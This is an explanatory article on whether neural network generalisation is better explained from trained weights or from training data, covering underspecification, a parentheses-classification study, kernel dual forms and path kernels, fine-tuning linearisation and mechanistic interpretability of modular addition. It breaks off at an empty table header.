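# Explaining how neural networks generalise: from their weights or from their training data

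## What are the two ways to explain a network's behaviour on new inputs?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train the network, a program repeatedly runs it on examples, measures the errors and changes the weights slightly to make the errors smaller. Generalisation, the network's behaviour on inputs that were not in its training data, is usually of more interest than its behaviour on the training examples, because the answers to those are already known.

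Researchers explain a network's behaviour on new inputs in two ways. Some examine the trained network's weights to find the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Others study how the training data led the network to behave as it does. Both approaches study the same chain of causes, in which training on the data shapes the weights and the weights determine how the network responds to an input.

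### From data to behaviour

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of a deep learning system. The architecture is the form of the function, $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The data are a finite set of examples from some source. The task is an objective, usually a loss $L(\theta)$, which measures how badly the network does on the data. The learning rule states how to change the weights, and it includes the random values from which they start. In its simplest form, gradient descent, the rule is

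$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

At each step, the program computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The number $\eta$ controls the size of these changes.

The data enter this rule only through the loss. The loss is usually an average over the training examples, so each example adds a term to the slope and pushes the weights in its own direction. After the last step, the architecture and the final weights alone determine the output for every possible input. So the data shape the loss, the loss shapes the weights, and the weights determine behaviour on new inputs. *SLT for AI Safety*, a series of posts on a branch of Bayesian statistics called singular learning theory, divides this chain more finely, into patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss, the course of learning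 and the algorithm in the final weights.

This whole chain can be observed, since, as Simon and colleagues point out, one can record every weight and every slope at every step. They attribute the difficulty to complexity. The ingredients interact in ways that are hard to calculate, and real data are hard to describe simply.

The training distribution is the source of a network's training examples, together with how often it produces each kind of example. Inputs of the kinds it produces are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The standard way to test a network is to hold back some examples from the same source during training and measure the network's accuracy on them. A good score is evidence that the network will perform well on average on future in-distribution inputs, but not that it will do so on OOD inputs.

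### Several rules can fit the same data

Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the correct output for each is the same number. The formulas $y = x$ and $y = x + x(x-1)(x-2)$ both fit, because the added term in the second is zero at all three inputs. They differ at $x = 3$, where the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. But if the source only ever produces 0, 1 or 2, further data from it will never distinguish them.

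The general name for this situation is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. They repeatedly trained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks performed about equally well on held-out data but differed on tests designed to probe other conditions.

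Under underspecification, networks with the same training and the same score fail in different ways, which distinguishes it from a more familiar problem. As an example of the familiar problem, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. Because the ink is informative in the training distribution, every well-trained network should rely on it and fail in the same way when it is absent.

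Inductive bias is whatever determines which solution training produces, whether it lies in the architecture, the starting weights or the training method. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) distinguishes hard from soft biases. A hard bias forbids some solutions, for instance by allowing only straight lines. A soft bias might allow polynomials of any order, $\sum_j w_j x^j$, but add to the loss a penalty such as $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$, which penalises higher powers more. Of the two formulas above, $y = x$ then has a penalty of $\gamma$, and the other, which multiplies out to $x^3 - 3x^2 + 3x$, has a penalty of $9\gamma + 9\gamma^2 + \gamma^3$. Nobody can write out the corresponding penalty for a large neural network, and finding out what its bias favours is itself a research problem.

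More data may not help, even with language models. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on strings consisting of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules define these strings: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, and what the model writes next does not affect the loss. The trained models still completed such prompts with matching counts in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 random seeds. Two comparison models, one given extra helpful training examples and the other extra misleading ones, reached the same minimal test loss but matched the counts at very different rates. Reizinger and colleagues therefore attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias. They also prove a similar result for prompts that are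 very rare, since few prompts in real text have a probability of exactly zero.

### The parentheses task

A task with the same design, but with yes-or-no answers, is simple enough to check by hand. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to read a string of parentheses and output "true" or "false". Write $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ for the number of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The two rules are:

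- Equal-Count accepts the string if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- Nested accepts it if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \geq c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, picture a string as a path that steps up at each "(" and down at each ")". Equal-Count accepts every path that ends at height zero, while Nested accepts only those that also never go below zero.

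| String | Height after each symbol | Equal-Count | Nested | Kind present in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accepts | accepts | yes |
| (() | 1, 2, 1 | rejects | rejects | yes |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accepts | rejects | no |

Every properly nested string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the rules can disagree only on strings like "())(", which have equal counts but are not properly nested. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of training. They trained on a million strings of up to 40 symbols, half of which pass both rules and half of which fail both. For the OOD test, they used another thousand strings with equal counts and faulty nesting.

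A network with perfect training accuracy may therefore be following either rule. Testing it on new strings from the training distribution does not show which, because the rules agree on those too. The test has to use strings on which they disagree, such as "())(". Li and colleagues score a rejection as correct, but this is a convention, since nothing in the training data makes Nested the right answer. A network could also follow neither rule, accepting some of the held-out strings and rejecting others for reasons nobody had considered. The networks that Li and colleagues trained did disagree with one another on these strings.

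### What each explanation would look like

For a weight-side explanation, researchers look inside one trained network for the parts that produce its behaviour. This is the programme of mechanistic interpretability, in which a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. A network that follows Equal-Count must compare two totals, and one that follows Nested must also detect whether the path ever dips below zero. In a transformer, the natural place to look is the attention heads, which set how much information each position in the string receives from each earlier position. Li and colleagues searched for heads that, at the end of the string, separate the positions where $o(j) < c(j)$ from the rest. Finding such a head is a reason to guess that the network follows Nested, and researchers can make this guess using only in-distribution strings. The head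 may not produce the verdict, so researchers usually check by ablation, which means disabling the head and seeing what changes.

A data-side explanation starts from the training set. No string's label favours either rule, but a string can still affect the outcome if it is harder for a network to accommodate under one rule than under the other. Wang and Murfet single out "almost nested" strings such as "(())))", which would be properly nested without its last two parentheses. Both rules reject these strings, but by Wang and Murfet's measure they make the Nested solution more complex and leave Equal-Count almost unaffected. The explanation would then be that networks trained on this set lean towards Equal-Count because it contains so many almost nested strings, and that with fewer of them more networks would follow Nested. One can test this by changing the proportion of almost nested strings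 and retraining.

Reading the weights may establish which rule a particular network follows, but not why training produced that rule or whether another run would. The training data alone cannot explain an individual network, since Li and colleagues got different rules from the same training set by changing the network's depth or the random seed. A complete explanation from the data must therefore also include the rest of the training setup, such as depth and seed.

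Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that the recipe for training a network is much easier to understand than the trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but training it produces millions of weights, and they doubt that those weights have a short description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but no one has found a short list for Go, and knowledge of the everyday world is presumably even harder to summarise. The same argument is also a problem for explaining a network from its training data. Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody can take in a large data set as a whole, and a recipe without its data explains only how networks in general come about, which is not enough to explain a particular one. Parentheses are easy to explain either way, because both the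 rules and the data are simple.

In practice, the two lines of work have stayed fairly separate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, covers training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, but classes it as non-mechanistic because it ignores internal computation. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra criticised methods that examine only a model's final state and proposed supplementing them with the study of training. Saphra later told Quanta Magazine (2025), adapting a geneticist's remark about evolution, that "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". Stochastic gradient descent is the commonly used version of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time.

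### Bottom-up, top-down and the case for both

*Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), from the AI company Anthropic, draws a related contrast. Researchers working bottom-up start with single units or small circuits and try to build up to behaviour, while those working top-down start with something a large model visibly does and look for its causes. The top-down approach is attractive because it lets researchers directly study reasoning or role-playing, which appear only in large models, whereas circuit analysis had mostly dealt with small, simplified ones.

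Grosse, Bae and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the top-down approach in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the research paper behind the post. Many internal processes, from rote recall to creative problem solving, could produce the same output, so outputs alone are weak evidence of which process a model used. The researchers therefore used influence functions to estimate how the weights, and through them the output, would change if a given example were added to the training data. They computed these estimates for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The distinction between top-down and bottom-up explanations does not exactly match the one between data and weights, since a top-down inquiry can identify neurons as well as training examples.

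Anthropic expected the two approaches to connect eventually. There is some basis for this, because the method based on training data can also divide an example's influence among the network's layers. But its estimates describe small changes near the final weights, and Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. Those are the events that someone who has found a circuit would most like to trace to the training data.

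In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that controlling a model's behaviour through its training data requires understanding both how data shape the model's internal structure and how that structure determines generalisation. They are concerned with alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Current alignment methods, such as further training on chosen examples or on human preferences, mostly work by changing the data, which affect behaviour only through the structure that forms inside the model. Because training is underspecified, models with equal training performance can contain different structures and generalise differently. The paper calls the corresponding skills learning to read (interpretability) and learning to write (patterning).

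The weights certainly determine a network's behaviour. It is less certain that they contain an algorithm people can understand, although the circuits found so far support this idea. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that trial and error has been enough so far. They reply that tinkerers built steam engines without theory until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made thermodynamics necessary. This analogy makes it plausible that some theory will be needed, but it is weaker evidence that theirs is the right one. The second objection is that such understanding is out of reach, and they concede that the degree needed for safety may be unattainable.

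### Three meanings of "dual"

Writers often describe the two approaches as dual to each other, and the word covers claims of very different strength.

In its loosest use, the term means only that the two approaches complement each other. Anthropic presents influence functions as complementary to circuit analysis. Simon and colleagues similarly compare the mathematical study of learning to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, two sciences that study the same system at different levels. Being complementary in this sense doesn't imply that a finding from one approach can be translated into a finding from the other.

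Interpretability researchers study how a given network generalises. Wang and Murfet consider the dual problem, patterning, which is to find training data that would produce a desired form of generalisation. Like other inverse problems, it may have many solutions or none. When many changes to the data would work, their method picks the smallest. They also note that no available change to the data will produce certain internal changes in the network.

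The strictest sense is an exact mathematical equivalence. The documentation of macroforecast, a forecasting package that implements a method by Goulet Coulombe, Goebel and Klieber, states it as an identity:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, y_i$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's prediction for a new input $x$, the $y_i$ are the outcomes in the training data, and $a_i(x)$ is the share that outcome $i$ has in this prediction. Outcomes with a positive share are added in proportion to that share, while those with a negative share are subtracted and so serve as contrasts. This is the dual form of the prediction. The parameters don't appear explicitly in it, and it shows which past observations matter rather than which input variables do. For linear models, the dual form provably always gives the same number as the ordinary formula in terms of weights.

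## When do weights and training examples give the same explanation?

The equivalence is exact for linear models because gradient descent builds their weights out of the training inputs. A linear model's prediction is $f(x) = w \cdot x$: multiply each number in the input by its own weight and add up the results. Take training inputs $x_i$ with targets $y_i$, and the squared-error loss $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$. Its slope is

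$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

Each example's term is the current error on that example times its input. So every training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights and does nothing else. Let $w_0$ be the starting weights and $a_i$ the total multiple of $x_i$ that training adds over the whole run. Then

$$w = w_0 + \sum_i a_i x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x) = w_0 \cdot x + \sum_i a_i K(x_i, x), \quad K(x_i, x) = x_i \cdot x$$

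The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. If the weights start at zero, the first term is zero and the prediction is a weighted sum over training examples. The equality holds after any number of steps and for any learning rate.

### A worked example

Let the training inputs be $x_1 = (1,0,0)$ with target 1 and $x_2 = (1,1,0)$ with target 0. Gradient descent starts from zero weights and uses a learning rate of 0.5.

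| Step | Coefficients $a$ | Weights $w$ | Prediction at (0,2,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.5, −0.25, 0) | −0.5 |
| 3 | (1, −0.375) | (0.625, −0.375, 0) | −0.75 |
| limit | (2, −1) | (1, −1, 0) | −2 |

The final weights fit both training examples. For the new input (0,2,0), the weights give the prediction $1\cdot 0 - 1\cdot 2 + 0\cdot 0 = -2$. The dual form gives the same prediction. The new input has similarity 0 to the first example and 2 to the second, and the examples' coefficients are 2 and −1, so the prediction is $2\cdot 0 - 1\cdot 2 = -2$.

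Only the second example contributes directly to the sum, but retraining without either example changes the prediction to 0. Without the first example, the prediction is 0 because zero weights already fit the second. The first example matters because it pushes the first weight up, which forces the second example's coefficient down to −1. An example's term in the dual form is therefore not the same as the effect of removing that example, which is what influence functions try to estimate.

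Forecasters use a version of the dual form that weights the outcomes $y_i$, and it divides the credit between the examples differently. Solving for the coefficients gives $a_1 = 2y_1 - y_2$ and $a_2 = y_2 - y_1$, so the prediction at (0,2,0) is $2a_2 = -2y_1 + 2y_2$. Since $y_2$ is 0, all of the −2 now comes from the first example. Both ways of dividing the sum are correct, so even here there is no single answer to how much an example contributed.

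The training data do not constrain the prediction at (0,0,1). Both training inputs have a zero in third place, so their similarities to (0,0,1) are 0 and gradient descent never changes the third weight. Training from $w_0 = (3,4,5)$ ends at $(1,-1,5)$, where the data determine the first two weights and the third keeps its initial value. This model predicts 5 at (0,0,1), while a model that started from zero predicts 0. A reader can compute either prediction exactly from the model's weights, but needs the training history to know that the 5 is an initial value.

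The training method matters too. Suppose the only example is (2,1) with target 5. Gradient descent from zero can only add multiples of (2,1), so it ends at the weights (2,1) and predicts 1 at (0,1). Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's slope and moves every weight by the same amount, ends at about (1.67, 1.67) and predicts 1.67. Both sets of weights fit the example perfectly. In general, the data determine what the model does along the directions that the training inputs span, and the starting point and training method determine the rest.

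### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

The same argument covers models that aren't linear in their inputs but are linear in a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$ computed from each input. Replacing $x$ with $\phi(x)$ in the derivation gives the kernel $K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) includes a proof that, with a small enough learning rate, gradient descent from zero weights converges to the solution of kernel regression, a standard method that works with the similarities alone.

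The choice of kernel is now an inductive bias. Take the earlier example in which the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have themselves as targets, and let the features be $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. Gradient descent from zero settles on

$$f(x) = \tfrac{5}{7}x + \tfrac{3}{7}x^2 - \tfrac{1}{7}x^3$$

This curve passes through all three points and gives about 2.14 at $x = 3$, whereas $y = x$ gives 3. Dividing the $j$-th term of the kernel by $10^j$ makes higher powers count for less and has the same effect as Wilson's penalty with $\gamma = 10$. The prediction at 3 then rises to about 2.94, even though the training examples are the same.

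A neural network is not linear in its weights, but it is nearly so if they move only a little. Simon and colleagues write the linearised network as

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights, and the features of $x$ are the entries of $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which measure how much the output for $x$ would change if each weight changed slightly. The corresponding kernel, $K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, is the neural tangent kernel. Under this kernel, two inputs are similar if a small change of weights that raises the output for one also raises it for the other.

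Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this kernel varies during training in an ordinary network but stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. During this kind of training, which researchers call lazy, each weight changes negligibly, but together these changes have a large effect on the output. The dual form then holds for the whole network, with the untrained network's output $f(x;\theta_0)$ in place of $w_0 \cdot x$.

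### When the network learns its features

Lazy training leaves out the adaptation of internal features to the task, which many researchers consider the main strength of neural networks. Simon and colleagues explain that features can still change at infinite width if the last layer's starting weights are scaled by one over the width, instead of one over its square root, because this forces the other weights to move more. They call this the rich regime.

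The difference also appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights barely changed even though the loss fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used.

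A network small enough to solve exactly shows what this does to the dual form. Replace each weight of the linear model by a product of two, so that $f(x) = \sum_j u_j v_j x_j$. The effective weights are $w_j = u_j v_j$. Start every $u_j$ at $s$ and every $v_j$ at 0, and train in very small steps. Since $u_j^2 - v_j^2$ then never changes, the tangent kernel at time $t$ is

$$K_t(x,x') = \sum_j \left(u_j^2 + v_j^2\right) x_j x'_j = \sum_j \sqrt{s^4 + 4\,w_j(t)^2}\; x_j x'_j$$

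If $s$ is large, the $s^4$ dominates and the kernel stays nearly constant. If $s$ is small, the kernel depends mostly on the weights learned so far. Now train again on the single example (2,1) with target 5:

- With $s = 10$, training is lazy. The effective weights end at (2.00, 1.00), as in ordinary linear regression, and the prediction at (0,1) is 1.00.
- With $s = 0.1$, the effective weights end at about (2.46, 0.08), and the prediction at (0,1) is 0.08. The kernel's weighting of the first input number has grown from 0.01 to 4.92, and that of the second only to 0.16. Growth feeds on itself, so the slightly stronger feature takes over.

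Together with sign descent, that makes three different predictions at (0,1) from the same single training example, so naming the example doesn't explain why they differ. In the rich case, we also need to know how similarly the network treats two inputs, which depends on the training run.

Larger networks show the same change in similarity. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate points on a circle from points inside it. For several points, they found the 100 most similar training examples, both by ordinary distance and by the network's own kernel. By the end of training, most of the examples chosen by the kernel had the same label, whereas those chosen by distance came from both classes. In networks trained on photographs or handwritten digits, similarities between classes were mixed at the start of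 training and close to zero afterwards.

This reorganisation did not extend to unfamiliar classes. After training on the digits 0 to 4, those digits formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional map of the features, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 did not. Even 7, which looks like 1, formed no cluster. Such maps can distort distances, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It does fit the same paper's theorem that the error left after training lies almost entirely in directions that the final kernel gives no weight. These directions correspond to the third weight in the linear example.

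Feature learning can also let networks learn from fewer examples than kernel methods need. Simon and colleagues cite proofs of this for cases where the correct answer depends on only a few directions in the input. Predictions from the lazy limit are therefore often too pessimistic.

### One layer at a time

Part of the dual form survives feature learning without any approximation. Most of a deep network's weights sit in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix $W$. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, apply to each such layer a result that Aizerman and colleagues published in 1964 for the perceptron, an early one-layer network. If $x_t$ is the layer's input at training step $t$, and $e_t$ is the error signal it receives (minus the learning rate times the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output), then

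$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_t (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t$$

The layer's output is its starting response, $W_0 x$, plus a sum of past error signals, each weighted by how closely the past input matches the present one. An input at right angles to every past input produces only $W_0 x$, as (0,0,1) did above.

Irie and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. They recorded the inputs to every layer for all 384,000 presentations of a training image. For each test image, they added up the similarities $x_t \cdot x$ by class. The class with the highest total matched the network's answer in 75% of cases at the first layer and 85% at the last when the network was right, and in 50% to 60% of cases when it was wrong. Chance would be about 10%. This is a good result for a measure that ignores the error signals, but leaving them out meant that the experiment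 tested only half of the formula.

They also trained a network first on digits and then on pictures of clothing, after which its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In one case it read a clear "1" as a "3", and the last layer's similarities were highest for dresses, which were class 3 in the clothing data. The sum still contained all the digit examples, and leaving out the clothing terms would have restored the old network exactly. The network's forgetting was therefore interference from later examples, which would be hard to see from the final weights alone.

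However, in the layer-by-layer form, $x_t$ is a training example only at the first layer. At higher layers, it is the output that the lower layers produced for a training example at that moment in training. The formula is exact because it takes these outputs as given, so it doesn't explain how the network learns features. Irie and colleagues add that the method can't be applied to a network whose training nobody recorded, and that it doesn't explain how the combined signals become a meaningful output.

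### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

In 2020, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a bolder claim: every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, which memorises its training data and predicts by similarity. The argument needs only the chain rule. Suppose training moves the weights continuously down the slope of the average loss over $N$ examples. The output for a new input $x$ changes because the weights change, and the weights change because of the errors on the training examples. Adding up these changes over the whole run gives

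$$f(x;\theta_T) = f(x;\theta_0) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^T K_t(x,x_n)\,\ell'_n(t)\,dt$$

Here $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$, and $\ell'_n(t)$ is the derivative of the loss on example $n$ with respect to the model's output. To make this look like a kernel machine, Domingos combined the kernels from throughout training into one "path kernel", with a coefficient for each example.

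The equation is correct, but researchers disagree about how to interpret it. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) defines a kernel machine as $b + \sum_i a_i k(x,x_i)$, where neither $b$ nor the coefficients $a_i$ may depend on $x$, but in Domingos's version both do. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) raises the same problem with the coefficients and proposes a weaker interpretation, that the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. It also shows that real training, which takes steps of finite size, adds an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes. This error vanishes for linear regression because the kernel never changes.

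Bell and colleagues remove the error by following the straight line between each pair of successive weight settings. The result is exact, but it is generally a collection of kernel machines, one for every training step. They prove that these combine into a single kernel machine for classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, provided the untrained network gives the same output for every input. The proof treats the final logarithm of the probabilities as part of the network, which makes the slope of the loss constant. Computing the kernel still requires the weights from every training step, so this dual form uses both the weights and the data.

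Guo and colleagues later extended the formula to training methods used in practice, proving versions for stochastic gradient descent and for popular refinements such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. These versions describe the average output over the random order of examples, up to an error proportional to the learning rate. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) calculates the next corrections. One reweights each example's contribution by the curvature of the loss, and another comes from the random choice of examples at each step. Both papers assume smooth activation functions, which excludes the widely used ReLU, although the image networks in the first paper used it.

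These results don't settle whether networks merely interpolate between memorised examples. Courtois and colleagues trained networks to fill in the inside of a shape from its outline. A large network reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those in training but failed on a more intricate one, which they take as support for Domingos. In a one-dimensional version, however, a network designed around the correct algorithm did learn it. After training on rows with 10 boundary points, its error on rows with 20 was only $10^{-7}$. Small changes to the architecture prevented the network from learning the algorithm.

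The chain-rule argument applies equally to the network that found the algorithm and the one that didn't, so it can't show that networks are unable to learn general rules. The two networks differ in the kernels they acquired, and the formula can't be used to find those kernels without training the networks.

### Fine-tuning

The equivalence is most likely to hold in practice when someone fine-tunes a pretrained model (trains it further on a small set of new examples), because the weights may not have to move far. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) say that kernel behaviour requires the linear approximation to be accurate at each step and the features to stay close to what they were before fine-tuning. They tested this on 14 language tasks.

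The kernel computed from the pretrained weights performed well only when the task was posed with a prompt, and in those cases it often described the course of fine-tuning too. To classify film reviews, for instance, one can append a prompt such as "It was ___" and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible", instead of attaching a new, untrained output layer. A proposed explanation is that a good prompt turns the task into one the model can nearly do already, so the errors are small and the weights hardly need to change.

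Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, which Malladi and colleagues show requires a different kernel. Early in training, Adam behaves much like sign descent, and the matching kernel is $\nabla f(x)\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla f(x'))$. In the example with input (2,1) and target 5, this kernel predicts 1.67 at (0,1), as sign descent did. It isn't symmetric in its two inputs, so it doesn't meet Bell and colleagues' definition of a kernel. Malladi and colleagues also cite a finding that no kernel describes the later stages of Adam training when each step uses many examples.

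Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning does not always stay in the linear regime. To keep it there, they add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. With this penalty, they prove a limit on how far the weights move, however long training lasts. Their limit on the gap between the real model and its linear approximation grows with training time, so the guarantee is strongest for short runs. Too strong a penalty can also make the fine-tuned model worse at its task.

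Where the approximation holds, the fine-tuned model has a dual form of its own:

$$f(x) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i,x)$$

The sum runs over only the fine-tuning examples, with coefficients $\alpha_i$, and the pretrained model takes the place of the starting weights. If the pretrained model's kernel is zero between an input and every fine-tuning example, the model's output on that input doesn't change. The fine-tuning data can explain what changed, but the rest of the model's behaviour comes from pretraining, when the features that determine this kernel were still forming.

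## What can a network's internals reveal about inputs it has never seen?

Someone who has a trained network can read every weight and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The weights determine the network's output for every possible input, so an algorithm recovered from them should give the network's answers even on inputs it has never seen. In practice, researchers rarely work from the weights alone. They also record activations on a set of inputs, so their explanations may depend on which inputs they chose.

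### Locating, describing and testing parts

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides interpreting a network into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions.

A single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. Singular value decomposition, an older method, finds the few directions along which the activations vary most. A newer method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of directions, using only a few for each input.

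Researchers describe a part of a network by finding what makes it active and what its activity changes later in the network. The simplest method is to collect the inputs on which the part is most active and see what they have in common. This can mislead, because it yields plausible descriptions even for arbitrary directions in the network's activation space. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from.

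Researchers usually test a description of what part of a network does by intervening on that part. They can ablate it, or replace its activity with activity recorded on another input, which is called patching. If the output changes as the description implies, the part probably carries the information described. But an intervention can also put the network into a state it never reaches normally, and the output may change for that reason alone.

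### An algorithm that covers every input

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) almost completely recovered the algorithm of a one-layer transformer that had learned to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

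The network adds numbers by rotating around circles:

1. The first weights turn each number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. This places the number on a circle. The network uses five such circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values to obtain the position of the sum, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$.
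3. The last weights give each candidate answer $c$ a score, $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, where the $\alpha_k$ are positive constants. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

Every cosine in the score equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. With a single circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, which leaves little margin for error. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. Since the score depends only on $a+b-c$, checking the 112 wrong values of this difference is enough to confirm this for all 12,769 pairs.

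The evidence came from both weights and activations. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores matched a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles, with an error below 0.55%. The formula in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose considerably. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the remainder had been slightly harmful. Deleting the ten matching directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.73).

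This is still the clearest example of an explanation that covers all possible inputs. It isn't a prediction about unfamiliar ones, because there were so few pairs that the researchers could run the network on all of them. But the algorithm explains why the network gets the untrained pairs right, which the test score alone does not.

The internals also showed signs of generalisation before the outputs did. The network memorised its training pairs quickly but learned to answer the rest correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. Using only the five final frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could see the circuit forming from about pass 1,400, while the test loss was still flat. They could do this only in hindsight, because they had to know which frequencies the finished network would use.

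Networks that answer every input correctly can still use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes other researchers' finding that different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theory of how wave-like features arise from random starting weights in two-layer networks.

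### Predicting which rule a network follows

For the parentheses task, Li and colleagues asked whether a network's activations on familiar strings could predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 classifiers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, varying the random seed and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. All reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings.

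On the held-out strings, which have equal counts but faulty nesting, 66 networks accepted everything, as Equal-Count requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, including three that rejected them all. Depth had the largest effect. None of the one-layer networks learned Nested, most two-layer networks behaved more like Nested than Equal-Count, and three-layer networks varied enormously. Weight decay favoured Equal-Count in networks with one or three layers but Nested in those with two. The number of heads made no significant difference. A different seed alone often changed the share of rejected strings by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

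Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, followed a third rule on the held-out strings: they accepted strings that began with "(" and rejected the rest. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, where it would often fail. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that other parts of the network override it on familiar inputs but not on new ones. If so, a mechanism can determine a network's output on new inputs even though it has no visible effect on familiar ones.

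As a sign of Nested, the researchers looked for heads that track violations, their name for positions by which more parentheses have closed than opened. A head does so on a string if, at the end of the string, some threshold of attention separates the violations from all other positions, with either group receiving more. It counts as hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Nearly all such heads belonged to one of two types:

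| String | Kind | Violations | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
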